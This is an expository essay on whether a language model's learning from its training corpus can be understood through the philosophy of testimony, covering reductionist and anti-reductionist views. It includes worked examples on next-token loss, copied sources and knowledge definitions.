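# What a language model learns from its training corpus, considered as inherited testimony

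## How people learn from testimony and how models learn from text

In philosophy, testimony is a spoken or written statement that something is so, from which others can learn it. A friend's report of last night's score is testimony, and so is a chemistry textbook. Most of what an adult knows about history, medicine or distant places came from other people's testimony. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, observes that philosophers mostly argue about how and when people learn from others, not about whether they do.

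A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depends on other people's words even more than a person does. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, its corpus, and nearly everything it can say about the world comes from what people (and, increasingly, other models) wrote there. It is an open question whether the philosophy of testimony, which was developed for human speakers and hearers, also applies to models. If it does, a model may inherit some of the standing that its sources' claims had; otherwise, it may resemble a well-read person only in the sentences it produces.

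### A date of birth

Suppose a woman named Ines believes that she was born on 14 March 1990. She can't remember her birth, but her parents told her the date when she was small and she has believed it ever since. *Justifying Beliefs Acquired through Testimony* discusses the same sort of case. Its author recalls knowing the date before being able to understand what an official document is, and adds that the parents probably supplied the date on the documents anyway. Ines's passport is probably not independent evidence of her birth date either, since that date may well have come from her parents too.

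When a person believes a date because her parents told her, she relies on testimony. Her testimonial justification is whatever makes it reasonable or legitimate to believe the date on their word. Philosophers disagree about what that is. Reductionists, from David Hume to Elizabeth Fricker today, hold that believing testimony is justified only by other grounds, such as observation, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists, such as Thomas Reid and more recently Tyler Burge, hold that testimony justifies belief by default, unless there is reason against it.

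At the age of five, Ines could not have stated any grounds for trusting her parents about dates. Many philosophers still want to say she was right to believe them, and they call what she had an entitlement, which is a justification one can have without being able to state it or reflect on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* compares it to the right to vote, which a citizen of the right age has without earning it or even knowing about it. Philosophers disagree about what grounds an entitlement. Burge requires that the belief come by a route likely to lead to truth, at least in normal circumstances. Fred Dretske grounds entitlement in the fact that we cannot help forming certain beliefs. Reliabilists need no separate notion, since they count a belief as justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, whatever the believer can say about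 it. The distinction between entitlement and justification often matters little in debates about human testimony, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* treat the two words as synonyms. It matters more for a language model, because it is in doubt whether the model can reflect on its sources.

Ines could also lose her justification. Tiozzo's *A Defense of Doxastic Defeaters* uses "defeater" broadly, for any consideration that reduces or removes the justification for a belief. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of a bowl labelled "sugar". The label justifies you in believing that the bowl holds sugar until you put some in your coffee and taste it. For Ines, a hospital register that gives the date as 15 March would be a rebutting defeater, because it would count against the claim itself.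 If an aunt told her that her parents once changed her date of birth on a form to get her into school early, that would undercut the source and leave Ines with no idea of the true date.

Defeaters also differ in whether the believer has noticed them. If Ines doubts her parents, her doubt is a psychological defeater. If she has a drawer full of evidence that they are careless with dates but never thinks about it, she has a normative defeater, which is a doubt she ought to have. A model's situation seems similar to the second case when its corpus contains both an error and its correction, as corpora often do, but it is hard to say what a model "ought" to doubt.

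Ines's parents meant to inform her, but much text has no such clear intention behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* presents C. A. J. Coady's influential definition, under which the speaker must offer the statement as evidence, have the competence or authority to make it truly, and direct it to people who need evidence on some unresolved question. A private diary fails that test. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes speaker testimony from hearer testimony. In speaker testimony, someone reasonably intends to convey information by an act of communication. In hearer testimony, a hearer reasonably takes the act as conveying information, whatever the speaker intended, so a historian can still learn from the diary.

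Lackey's division of testimony into a speaker's half and a hearer's half is useful for thinking about a corpus. A person who writes an encyclopedia article meets the speaker's condition even if they never think of a machine reading it. The hearer's condition requires someone who reasonably takes the words as conveying information, and one cannot assume that a network in training does this.

### What happens in pretraining

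Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes it roughly as follows. Software splits every document into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model is a network of simple computing units with numerical weights on the connections between them. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary will come next. After "To be or not to", "be" should get a high probability.

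The training program then looks up which token actually comes next in the document, and works out the loss, a number for how badly the prediction fitted:

loss = −ln P(actual next token | preceding tokens)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the unit is the nat. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.105. At 0.5 it is 0.693, and at 0.01 it is 4.605, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and the program moves on to more text from a corpus that may contain trillions of words.

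The formula contains the actual next token, the tokens before it and the model's probability, but no term for truth. If a document contains a false sentence, the program adjusts the weights to make that sentence more probable, just as it would for a true one. Truth affects training only indirectly, through whatever tendency people have to write true things more often or more consistently than false ones.

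### The capital of Australia

A small calculation makes this concrete. Suppose that 100 documents in a corpus contain the words "The capital of Australia is", that 90 of them go on with "Canberra" and 10 with "Sydney", and that nothing earlier in the documents tells the two groups apart. Treat each name as a single token. If the model gives Canberra the probability q and Sydney the rest, its average loss on these documents is

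L(q) = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.9, where the loss reaches its minimum of about 0.325 nats. A model that gave Canberra a probability of 0.99 would be closer to the truth about Australia but would have a higher average loss, about 0.470 nats. A model that was certain of Canberra would have an infinite loss, because it would have given zero probability to something that ten documents contain.

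If the numbers are swapped, so that 90 documents have Sydney, the lowest loss is again 0.325, and the model reaches it by giving Sydney a probability of 0.9. Training has worked correctly in both cases, and the model has learned what people say and how often they say it.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing distinguishes the documents. In a real corpus the text before the sentence varies. If all ten Sydney documents opened in some recognisable way, a model could lower its loss toward zero by predicting Sydney after that opening and Canberra everywhere else. It would then have learned something about who says what, beyond a tally of the answers, but not who is right. The answer also depends on how the software picks tokens. If it always picks the most probable one, the answer is Canberra every time and the ten mistaken documents have no visible effect. This method would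 also hide a correct answer that only a minority of documents gave. If the software instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, about one answer in ten is Sydney.

A model may contain more than word frequencies. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that because developers pretrain models to reduce prediction error, models do nothing but predict tokens. This confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of the system. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the board position from the network's internal activity, and when they altered the part that encoded one square, the predicted move changed to suit the altered board. Learning to predict the text had led the network to track the game the text described. Later work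 suggests that it did so with a patchwork of local rules instead of one consistent model of the game. The Othello case also differs from the Australian one in that the moves in a transcript make up the game, so the transcript cannot be mistaken about it in the way a web page can be mistaken about Australia.

Post-training follows pretraining and turns a system that continues text into one that answers questions. Developers train the model further on curated examples of prompts and good responses, then use human rankings of its answers to favour those that are helpful, honest and harmless. Accuracy can enter the training signal more directly at this stage. If rankers mark down "Sydney", its probability can fall well below one in ten, whatever the corpus contained. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that training on such preferences selects internal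 states for their part in producing factually accurate answers, and so can give those states the function of representing the world, which next-token prediction alone seems unsuited to do. The argument has some force, but the signal is only as good as the rankers' knowledge. They can check only a small part of what the model learned in pretraining, and they learned most of what they check it against from other people.

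### Five definitions of knowledge, and a survey

Researchers often write that a language model "knows" a fact when it fills in a blank correctly, as in "The capital of Germany is __". By that test, the Australian model knows that Canberra is the capital. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) think this usage is too loose. They took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy, restated each for language models, and asked philosophers and computer scientists which ones they accepted.

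They start from a definition of belief, on which a model believes a proposition p if it gives p high confidence relative to the alternatives. The Australian model therefore believes that Canberra is the capital, and its twin with the swapped corpus believes that Sydney is. The table gives the five definitions, the philosopher behind each, and the main survey results. "Agree" means a rating of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "disagree" means 1 or 2.

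| Definition | A model knows p when | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge, for true belief (Sartwell) | p is true, and the model believes p and all that follows from it, and nothing that conflicts with it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| j-knowledge, for justified (Nozick) | p is true, the model believes p, and some method can supply a rationale for p | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
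| g-knowledge, for *sui generis*, "of its own kind" (Williamson) | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| v-knowledge, for virtue (Zagzebski) | p is true, the model believes p, and its cause for believing p is motivated only by truthfulness | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| p-knowledge, for predictive (Austin) | the model probably tb-knows p and the relevant claims that follow from p | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

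Some of these restatements are rough. The version of g-knowledge does not require p to be true, which may partly explain why so few philosophers liked it. The version of tb-knowledge requires belief in everything that follows logically from p, which is more than any human believes. Respondents did not see this clause, and Fierro and colleagues suggest that leaving it out may have affected the answers. They also suspect that the word "useful" in their wording of p-knowledge misled some people.

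A small test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, shows how much the choice of definition matters. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model does not tb-know that they are. When asked to explain step by step, it gave a sound account, including that monotremes are mammals that lay eggs, and Fierro and colleagues therefore count the fact as j-knowledge. They also count it as p-knowledge, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is true most of the time. The model probably gave that generalisation because people often write it, and a model that learns what people say will learn the generalisation along with the exception.

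The survey had 105 respondents, of whom 50.4% described themselves as philosophers and 36.2% as computer scientists. Most accepted that non-humans can know things, with only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists denying it. When asked whether language models know anything now, 11% of philosophers said yes and 54% said no, while computer scientists split almost evenly, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. When asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of philosophers said yes and 33% said no, compared with 55% and 21% of computer scientists.

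These figures deserve some caution because Fierro and colleagues surveyed volunteers recruited through mailing lists, research groups and personal contacts. The percentages imply that only about 38 computer scientists answered, so one person's answer shifts that group's results by more than two and a half percentage points. "Now" in the survey meant 2024, and models have changed a great deal since. The survey is better evidence that the two professions use the word "know" differently than of what either would conclude about a current system.

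To establish j-knowledge, Fierro and colleagues would trace the model's belief to training data that unambiguously states p, or to reasoning that supports it. Tracing a belief to a document identifies its source but doesn't show whether that source was reliable. For v-knowledge, they would also check whether the model can tell reliable training data from unreliable, for instance with a probe, a simple classifier that reads information out of a network's internal activity. Reductionists require something similar of a human hearer. Neither test fits entitlement well. Anti-reductionists would grant that Ines knew her birthday at five, even though she had no rationale to offer and had never sorted her sources.

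### Belief, justification and what a user can learn

"Does the model know?" can mean at least three things: whether the model has beliefs or knowledge at all, whether any beliefs it has are justified, and whether a person can learn from its answers. The theory of testimony can start from the second question because people's capacity for belief and knowledge is hardly ever disputed, but an account of models has to start from the first.

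Views on whether models have beliefs vary widely. Some people think applying the word to models is a category mistake, while Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that if we literally and reliably describe models as answering questions, we should accept that they have the beliefs that answering presupposes. Evidence from inside the networks is mixed. Millière and Buckner describe work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann on probes that seemed to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They were apparently detecting something that merely correlates with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

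Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, proposes that language models can have tacit knowledge, a concept she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has explicit knowledge if it looks up a stored statement such as "Paris is the capital of France". It merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule, whatever goes on inside. Tacit knowledge lies between the two. The system stores no such statement, but some structure inside it corresponds to the fact and causes the behaviour. Her evidence includes an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a network's internal association to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The network's answers to related questions changed to match. For example, it described the walk to the tower as passing the Brandenburg Gate.

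Budding concedes that calling such states "knowledge" is controversial, and the experiment gives a good reason for caution. The edit replaces a structure that caused the answer "Paris" with one that causes "Berlin". The new structure may cause behaviour just as effectively as the old one, but an experimenter put it there, and nobody testified that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. So a state can be belief-like in Budding's sense while its justification remains unsettled. Justification doesn't guarantee truth either. If Ines's parents misread the calendar in the delivery room, her belief is false, but she is still reasonable to hold it.

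People may be able to learn from a speaker who does not believe what she says. In the standard case, a creationist schoolteacher named Stella rejects evolution but teaches it accurately from books by biologists. Her pupils seem to learn things about evolution that she does not know herself. *Epistemology of Testimony*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even allows that a testifier could be a reliable robot with no freedom to deceive. If such cases are sound, a model that believes nothing could still be a source of knowledge for its users, and the fact that people learn from it would not show that it knows anything.

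Some philosophers respond to the Stella case by applying the requirement to the first speakers in the chain instead. On this view, the pupils can know only if those speakers, here the biologists, knew in some way other than by testimony. Lackey and others have offered counterexamples to this view too. For a language model, the requirement would apply to whoever first established that Canberra is the capital, and the model would only need to pass that fact on.

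## The view that testimony needs independent support

A reductionist holds that a hearer needs her own grounds for thinking a report is true, even if somebody at the start of the chain knew that Canberra is the capital. This seems sensible in ordinary life, since most people have believed something false on another person's word and become choosier afterwards. A language model is a hard case for the view because a model that learns from text lacks much of what a person would use to check a report.

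### Hume on witnesses

The classic statement of this view is *Of Miracles* (1748), by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume argues that we can see no necessary connection between a person's reporting something and its being so. We believe witnesses because we have found that the facts usually match their reports. Experience also teaches us why they match: memory is fairly reliable, people are mostly inclined to tell the truth, and they feel shame when caught in a lie. If we had not discovered this, Hume thinks, we would place no confidence in human testimony.

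Trust of this kind comes in degrees. We are doubtful when a hundred observations support a conclusion and fifty oppose it, but fairly sure when only one opposes it. Hume wants hearers to weigh witnesses the same way. We grow suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, when they are few or of doubtful character, when they have an interest in what they affirm, and when they speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. An unlikely claim needs stronger witnesses than a likely one. Hume's example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. The prince had never met anything like it, and Hume says he "reasoned justly", although the reports were true. Hume accepts that a careful hearer will sometimes reject a true report.

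### Fricker on monitoring the speaker

The Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Fricker gave the view a detailed modern form in *Against Gullibility* (1994), which starts from the gap between "she asserted that P" and "P". Every competent speaker knows that people lie and make honest mistakes, often on some subjects. If a good share of assertions are false, the bare fact that someone asserted something is a poor reason to believe it.

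The speaker's trustworthiness closes the gap between her saying that P and P being true. Fricker defines trustworthiness for a single utterance. The utterance must be sincere, and the speaker must be competent on the point, meaning that if she sincerely asserted P on that occasion, P would be true. Fricker makes this a fact about the speaker that a hearer can find out without already knowing whether P is true. If Ines can see that it is raining, she knows that a man who says so is speaking truly, but she has learned nothing about the weather from him.

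Fricker asks the hearer to monitor the speaker, so that if there were signs of untrustworthiness the hearer would notice them and respond. This does not require investigating every acquaintance. Much of the monitoring happens without conscious thought, and the hearer may be able to report only that she didn't like the look of someone. Unless a sign appears to the contrary, she may assume that the speaker is sincere and that he is competent on everyday matters such as his own name, job or breakfast. So if a stranger tells Ines where he works, she can believe him as long as nothing seems off, but if he tells her what causes migraines, she needs to know something about his medical knowledge.

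A good track record helps, but Fricker prefers an explanation of why the speaker said something. She mentions Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expected food every morning because it had always been fed, until the day its feeder came to kill it. The chicken had seen a lot of the feeder's behaviour without understanding the feeder.

Philosophers call Fricker's project local reduction, because the aim is to find grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular occasion. Global reduction is the more ambitious attempt to show, without relying on anyone's word, that testimony in general is reliable. Fricker calls that hopeless, since children acquire their language and most of their picture of the world by simply trusting people. She also thinks it is unnecessary, because an adult can assess a speaker using background beliefs that came from testimony, as long as the assessment doesn't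 rely on that speaker's word.

### Coady's objection and a reply

C. A. J. Coady argues that no one person has observed enough to carry out the global reduction. O'Brien (2020), in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony*, explains that Coady finds a "fatal ambiguity" in Hume's appeal to "our" observation of the truthfulness of testimony. If "our" covers everybody's pooled observations, the argument is circular, because each of us knows about nearly all of them through testimony. If it covers only one person's own observations, there are far too few. Coady points out that many people have never seen a baby born, or checked the circulation of the blood or the geography of the world.

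Hume may not have meant such a general claim. He writes of the match between a "particular kind of report" and a kind of object, which suggests a separate record for each subject. Faulkner (1998), in *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, argues that readers have misunderstood which regularities Hume had in mind. But Coady's objection still applies to anyone who defends the general claim.

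Shogenji (2006), in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, defends the general claim by pointing out how much a person can check indirectly. Suppose you hear a report of snow in Maine, and people have told you that southbound trains usually come from there. You can then look at the roof of a southbound train. Your expectation of snow on the roof rests on two pieces of testimony, which looks circular. Shogenji avoids the circle by treating the credibility of testimony as a hypothesis to test, without presuming it. Let C be the hypothesis that testimony is generally credible, T the fact that you received these reports, and N your own sight of the snowy roof. Then, by the rules of probability,

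P(C | N, T) > P(C | T) whenever P(N | C, T) > P(N | T)

If credible testimony would make snow on the roof more likely, then seeing the snow makes it more likely that the testimony is credible. Suppose the testimony has a 0.5 probability of being credible, and the chance of snow on the roof is 0.8 if it is credible and 0.2 if it is not. Seeing the snow raises the probability that the testimony is credible to 0.8. Real checks are usually weaker, but people make them all day without noticing.

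This answers Coady's complaint about scarcity better than a complaint about range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection that testimony is not one kind of thing, since your friends are probably very reliable about the music they like and less so about politics. Seeing a snowy roof is decent evidence about the reliability of weather reports but very little evidence about the reliability of chemistry textbooks.

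Local reduction also has problems. Small children have not lived long enough to confirm that their parents are reliable, and a traveller who asks a stranger for directions knows almost nothing about him, yet both seem right to believe what they hear. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Fricker's (1995) review of Coady's book, *Critical notice: Telling and Trusting*, for a compromise under which adults need positive reasons to believe testimony but young children need only lack reasons for doubt. Some philosophers also cite psychological research suggesting that people are bad at spotting false testimony, which would mean that Ines's monitoring helps her less than she thinks. Others dispute that reading of the evidence.

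### A learner with nothing but text

A reductionist can consider a language model as a speaker or as a hearer. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, treats the model as a speaker and argues that it does not qualify as a credible ordinary testifier on a reductionist account. During pretraining the model is a hearer, if it is either, and a reductionist has to ask what it could check its sources against.

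A model trained only on text seems to have nothing that could support its corpus in the way global reduction requires. Shogenji insists that the checking evidence must be the subject's own perception and memory, and such a model cannot perceive what its text describes. It does test an expectation with every token it predicts, but it only ever observes more text. A successful prediction confirms that people write "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is", and a model trained on a corpus that had "Sydney" there instead would get exactly as much confirmation for "Sydney".

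The lack of perception also affects how the model learns what words mean. Shogenji imagines someone who learns that "amer" means bitter by noticing that people say it when they taste things she finds bitter. The experiences that teach her the word are also evidence that the speakers are telling the truth, so by the time she understands people she already has some reason to trust them. A text-only model learns "bitter" from text where it appears near words like "coffee" and "quinine", and has no taste experiences to compare with what people say.

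Whether a language model can achieve local reduction depends on how strictly one defines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's definition requires reasons that do not ultimately rest on testimony, and a text-only model has none. Fricker's version is less strict, because it lets a hearer judge a speaker using what she learned from other people. A trained model can draw on a great deal of text about who tends to be wrong and why, including that people who sell supplements have an interest in praising them. The model cannot observe a speaker's tone of voice or manner, which Fricker relies on to judge sincerity, but some of Hume's warning signs still appear in writing, such as contradiction, self-interest and excessive vehemence.

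Fricker, however, wants the monitoring to govern what the hearer accepts, and the rule that adjusts a model's weights contains no such step. A network gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If P is the probability the model gave the actual next token and the loss is −ln P, training pushes that token's score up with a strength proportional to 1 − P. The push is almost ten times as strong for a token given a probability of 0.01 as for one given 0.9 (0.99 compared with 0.1). Training therefore pushes the model harder toward an improbable statement than a probable one, whereas Hume advised hearers to resist improbable statements.

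During training, the model improves its estimate of what people write, and a surprising sentence is informative about that, so it would be unfair to call the model credulous for learning from it. But the network would have to learn any monitoring for trustworthiness during training, and only experiments can show whether it learns to favour reliable sources.

### Three witnesses and three copies

A defender of the model could reply that it doesn't need its own observations because it has so many witnesses. When independent sources agree, their agreement supports a claim in a way that no single source could.

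Take a claim with a prior probability of 0.1, which is to say odds of 1 to 9. Suppose that each source reports the claim with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. A report is then 7/3 times as likely if the claim is true, and each independent report multiplies the odds by that ratio. After three of them the odds are

(1/9) × (7/3)³ = 343/243 ≈ 1.41

which is a probability of about 0.59. Now suppose that two of the three reports are copies of the first. A copy repeats the original whether the claim is true or false, so it multiplies the odds by 1. The odds stay at (1/9) × (7/3) ≈ 0.26, and the probability is about 0.21, however many copies there are.

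Most real cases lie in between. The middle column below assumes that each report after the first has an even chance of being a copy of an earlier one, and that the hearer can't tell which ones are copies.

| Number of matching reports | All independent | Each later one has an even chance of being a copy | All copies of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
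| 3 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Six reports nearly settle whether a claim is true if they are independent, but leave it at even odds if their independence is doubtful. Reports are independent here if, once you fix whether the claim is true, one source's report gives no further clue to what another will report. Sources can fail this test without copying each other, for instance if they all learned from the same faulty textbook.

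This is the main difficulty on the web. A news agency sends out a story and a hundred sites print it. Someone copies a sentence from an encyclopedia onto a quiz page, and a student copies it from there into an essay. Ines's passport is a small example, since it probably repeats what her parents said. In training, every copy adjusts the weights again, so a much-copied claim gains probability as though many people had found it out separately. Developers remove many duplicate documents before training, but software that compares wording can miss paraphrases and can also discard honest reports that happen to use the same words.

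Scholars use shared mistakes to work out which manuscripts were copied from which, and a language model might pick up similar traces of copying. To use them, it would need some representation of how texts descend from one another, beyond how often a sentence occurs.

Even if the sources were perfectly independent, the reductionist would still need to know that they are right more often than wrong, and agreement alone cannot establish this. On a yes-or-no question, two independent sources that are each right 70% of the time agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. Two independent sources that are each wrong 70% of the time also agree in 58% of cases, so someone who could see only how often each pair agreed could not tell which pair was more reliable.

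Agreement between sources gives the model better evidence when a question has many possible answers. If two independent sources are each wrong 30% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over a hundred wrong answers, they will agree on the same wrong answer only about nine times in ten thousand. They will agree on the right one 49% of the time. Agreement on an exact date or a long number can therefore be strong evidence. But this depends heavily on the assumption that errors are spread out, which is often false. For example, people who get Australia's capital wrong tend to choose Sydney.

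### Records that nobody asserted

A corpus also contains material that is not testimony in any ordinary sense, such as server logs, sensor readings and records of games. Nobody asserts each line of a temperature log. If a model can learn about the world from such records, it may have a starting point that does not depend on taking people at their word.

Othello-GPT is the best-known example of how much a network can learn from sequences alone. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole position. Othello-GPT was trained only on transcripts of moves, with no description of the board, but it learned to track the position.

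The result supports less than it might seem to, for three reasons. The network may have relied on a patchwork of local rules. A transcript, unlike a web page, cannot be wrong about its subject. The network could also have learned a structure from the moves without learning what the structure belonged to, since the transcripts would have worked just as well if someone had renamed all the squares by a consistent code or played the games with coins.

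The same gap appears with a weather station's log. A model could learn from the numbers alone that some quantity rises and falls once a day and once a year, but it learns that the quantity is temperature and the station is in Canberra from the heading, which a person wrote. The heading and the numbers can still support each other. If people elsewhere in the corpus write that July is Canberra's coldest month, and the column headed "July" has the lowest figures, the match would be a surprising coincidence if headings and sentences were mostly unreliable. This is Shogenji's argument applied to the log instead of the snowy roof, and it seems sound as far as it goes.

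A strict reductionist will object that the model still depends on testimony that the log is genuine, since an invented table looks the same as a real one. This objection is strong against tables that people typed in, but weaker against files that a sensor produced and a program copied. Coady's worry about scarcity applies in either case, because most subjects, such as the causes of the French Revolution, leave no such records.

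### Images and rewards checked by a program

Developers now train many models on images as well as text. A photograph is closer to an observation than a sentence is, because light from the scene produced it, whatever the photographer believed. A model that has learned from many pictures of platypuses can use them to partly check written descriptions of their bills. But people chose the pictures and wrote the captions that link them to the word "platypus", and anyone can fake an image. A photograph also provides little information about dates, causes or laws, which make up much of what people learn from books.

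Rewards checked by a program are a clearer case of independent support. For example, the model writes code, a computer runs it against a set of tests, and the training program strengthens whatever led to a pass. Suppose that programmers have written in a manual that a certain command sorts a list and returns nothing. Code that follows the manual will pass, while code that expects the command to return the sorted list will fail. People wrote the tests, but whether the code passes depends on what happens when it runs, not on anyone's word. If the checker merely compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, however, the model is learning from the word of whoever wrote the key.

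Passing such a test can count in favour of the manual, just as the snowy roof counted in favour of the weather report, but it is doubtful that it counts in favour of history books. Fricker calls testimony a "rag-bag category" in how likely it is to be true, because people's accuracy depends so much on the subject, and a good record in software manuals is weak evidence about biographies. This training therefore helps with local reduction, in a few technical fields, much more than with global reduction.

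Even for software, the model itself may not gain a justification for trusting testimony. Shogenji requires only that the evidence be among the subject's own mental states and that sound rules of inference lead from it to trust, even if the subject could not make the inference herself. If a network's internal states can count as evidence, a model whose weights carry the results of millions of test runs could perhaps meet that standard. Fricker's standard is stricter, since the hearer must be able to defend the belief. A model can write a defence of a software manual when asked, but it may have learned that defence from people's writing too, with no contribution from the test runs.

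## The view that testimony may be believed by default, even by learners who cannot reflect on their sources

At five, Ines could not have defended her trust in her parents, and few people would hold that against her. Fricker eventually made an exception for young children, who may believe what they hear unless they have reason to doubt it. Anti-reductionists extend the same right to everyone. They also reject the picture of a lone hearer who must vet every report herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think people can gain so much knowledge from testimony only because they belong to a community of knowers. If anti-reductionists are right, a text-only model's lack of independent evidence may not count against it.

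### Reid on trust and caution

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume's, set out this view in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). He thought that people have two matching natural dispositions. They tend to say what they think (the principle of veracity), and even a great liar tells the truth far more often than he lies. They also tend to believe what others tell them (the principle of credulity). Hume thought that this trust comes from experience. Reid replied that if it did, small children would trust the least, because they have the least experience, and would grow more trusting with age. Instead, small children believe almost anything and become more careful after people have deceived them.

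This is decent evidence that trust comes before caution, but it doesn't show that the trust is justified, because people could be born with a bad habit. Reid defended the trust by comparing testimony with the senses. We don't prove that our eyes are reliable before believing there is a tree in front of us, and Reid thought we have a similar right to believe a neighbour who tells us about the tree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary of his view, God or nature has given us a disposition to tell the truth, a disposition to believe what we hear, and some sense of when to distrust a speaker.

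A model has at most part of this equipment. It benefits from writers' truthfulness, even though they were writing for other people. But its weights are random when training starts, so any disposition to believe or sense of whom to distrust must come from training.

### Coady's Martians

C. A. J. Coady goes further than Reid and argues that we could not make sense of a community whose reports were mostly false. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, a review that covers Coady's book, calls this kind of argument transcendental, meaning that it starts from something we plainly do and works out what must be true for that to be possible.

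Hume held that we learn from observation that reports usually match the facts. If so, we might have learned that they usually don't. Coady asks us to imagine Martians whose reports usually don't match the facts. Explorers land and try to learn the language by noting what the Martians say near trees, in the rain and so on. If what the Martians say has no regular connection with their surroundings, the explorers will never work out which sound means "tree", or even be able to tell that the Martians are making reports. To recognise reports, they have to find that many of them are true.

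The argument is convincing for words like "tree" and "rain", but weaker for much of what people learn from books. Once the explorers knew the language, the Martians could mislead them about Martian history for years, and the explorers would still understand what they said.

Coady's argument also works differently for a model, because the explorers learn by matching sounds to trees, which a text-only model can't observe. A model would learn just as easily from a corpus with "Canberra" and "Sydney" swapped, so its success in learning a language is no evidence that the corpus is true. The argument applies better to the people who wrote the corpus. They learned their first words from speakers who mostly used them correctly, so we can expect a corpus to be mostly right about trees and rain. This gives us a reason to trust the corpus on such subjects that the model lacks, though an anti-reductionist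 would say the model doesn't need one.

### Burge on intelligible messages

The best-known modern defence of default trust is Tyler Burge's 1993 paper "Content Preservation". Under his Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept a proposition if someone presents it as true and she finds it intelligible, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Presenting something as true includes asserting, reporting, certifying or agreeing with it. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) examines the principle in detail and gives the example of a stranger who tells you that she grew up in Spokane and that the weather there is nothing like Seattle's. You have no evidence for or against her trustworthiness, so under the principle you may believe her.

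Burge thinks that the principle holds because of what reason is, and that we can see this without collecting evidence about how honest people are. His argument runs as follows:

1. An intelligible message is a sign of a rational source.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth.
3. So an intelligible message is a sign of truth.
4. So a hearer who understands messages and believes them is using a reliable route to true beliefs, at least in normal conditions, and this entitles her to believe them.

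A sign in this sense can mislead, which is why the principle allows for stronger reasons on the other side.

The first premise rests on what it takes for a message to have content that could be true or false. Lines scratched on a rock mean "the well is dry" only if they come from someone with beliefs about wells, intentions, and some practical dealings with the world. Burge thinks that anything with such beliefs and intentions, whether human or Martian, must also use reasons in forming them.

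Burge supports the second premise by pointing out that a rational being relies on capacities such as perception, memory and reasoning, which mostly produce true beliefs and help to correct false ones. A rational person also doesn't make assertions about matters outside her competence.

Lying is an obvious difficulty, since it is often in a speaker's interest. Burge answers that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of the speaker's interests. A liar may be acting sensibly, all things considered, but she is working against that function, so her reason conflicts with itself. A hearer may presume that a speaker has no such conflict unless there are signs of some special motive.

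Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle and thinks people are mostly sincere, but he doubts that either follows from the nature of reason. One of his objections is that a thing can have a function without performing it reliably. A rabbit's alarm system exists to detect danger, yet it may go off more often when there is no danger than when there is, because a false alarm does the rabbit little harm. Another objection is that much of what people report is what they have seen, and by 2003 Burge himself had given up the claim that perception must be reliable in normal conditions.

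Graham explains why this matters using a distinction from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A process is conditionally reliable if it gives mostly true outputs when its inputs are mostly true, as memory does. Suppose that speakers' beliefs on some yes-or-no question are true 80% of the time, and that speakers say what they believe 95% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The proportion of true statements is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. Perfect sincerity would raise it only to 0.80. Pretraining has the same limit, since a model that perfectly reproduced the claims in its corpus would still repeat all of its errors.

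Graham's remaining objection, the hardest to answer, is to Burge's treatment of lying. Graham agrees that the function of reason is to give a person true beliefs even when she would prefer false ones. But an assertion is an action, and people choose actions for practical reasons. Someone who takes a nap because she wants rest more than a walk in the park is not irrational in any respect. It is unclear why someone who lies to prevent a great harm should be different.

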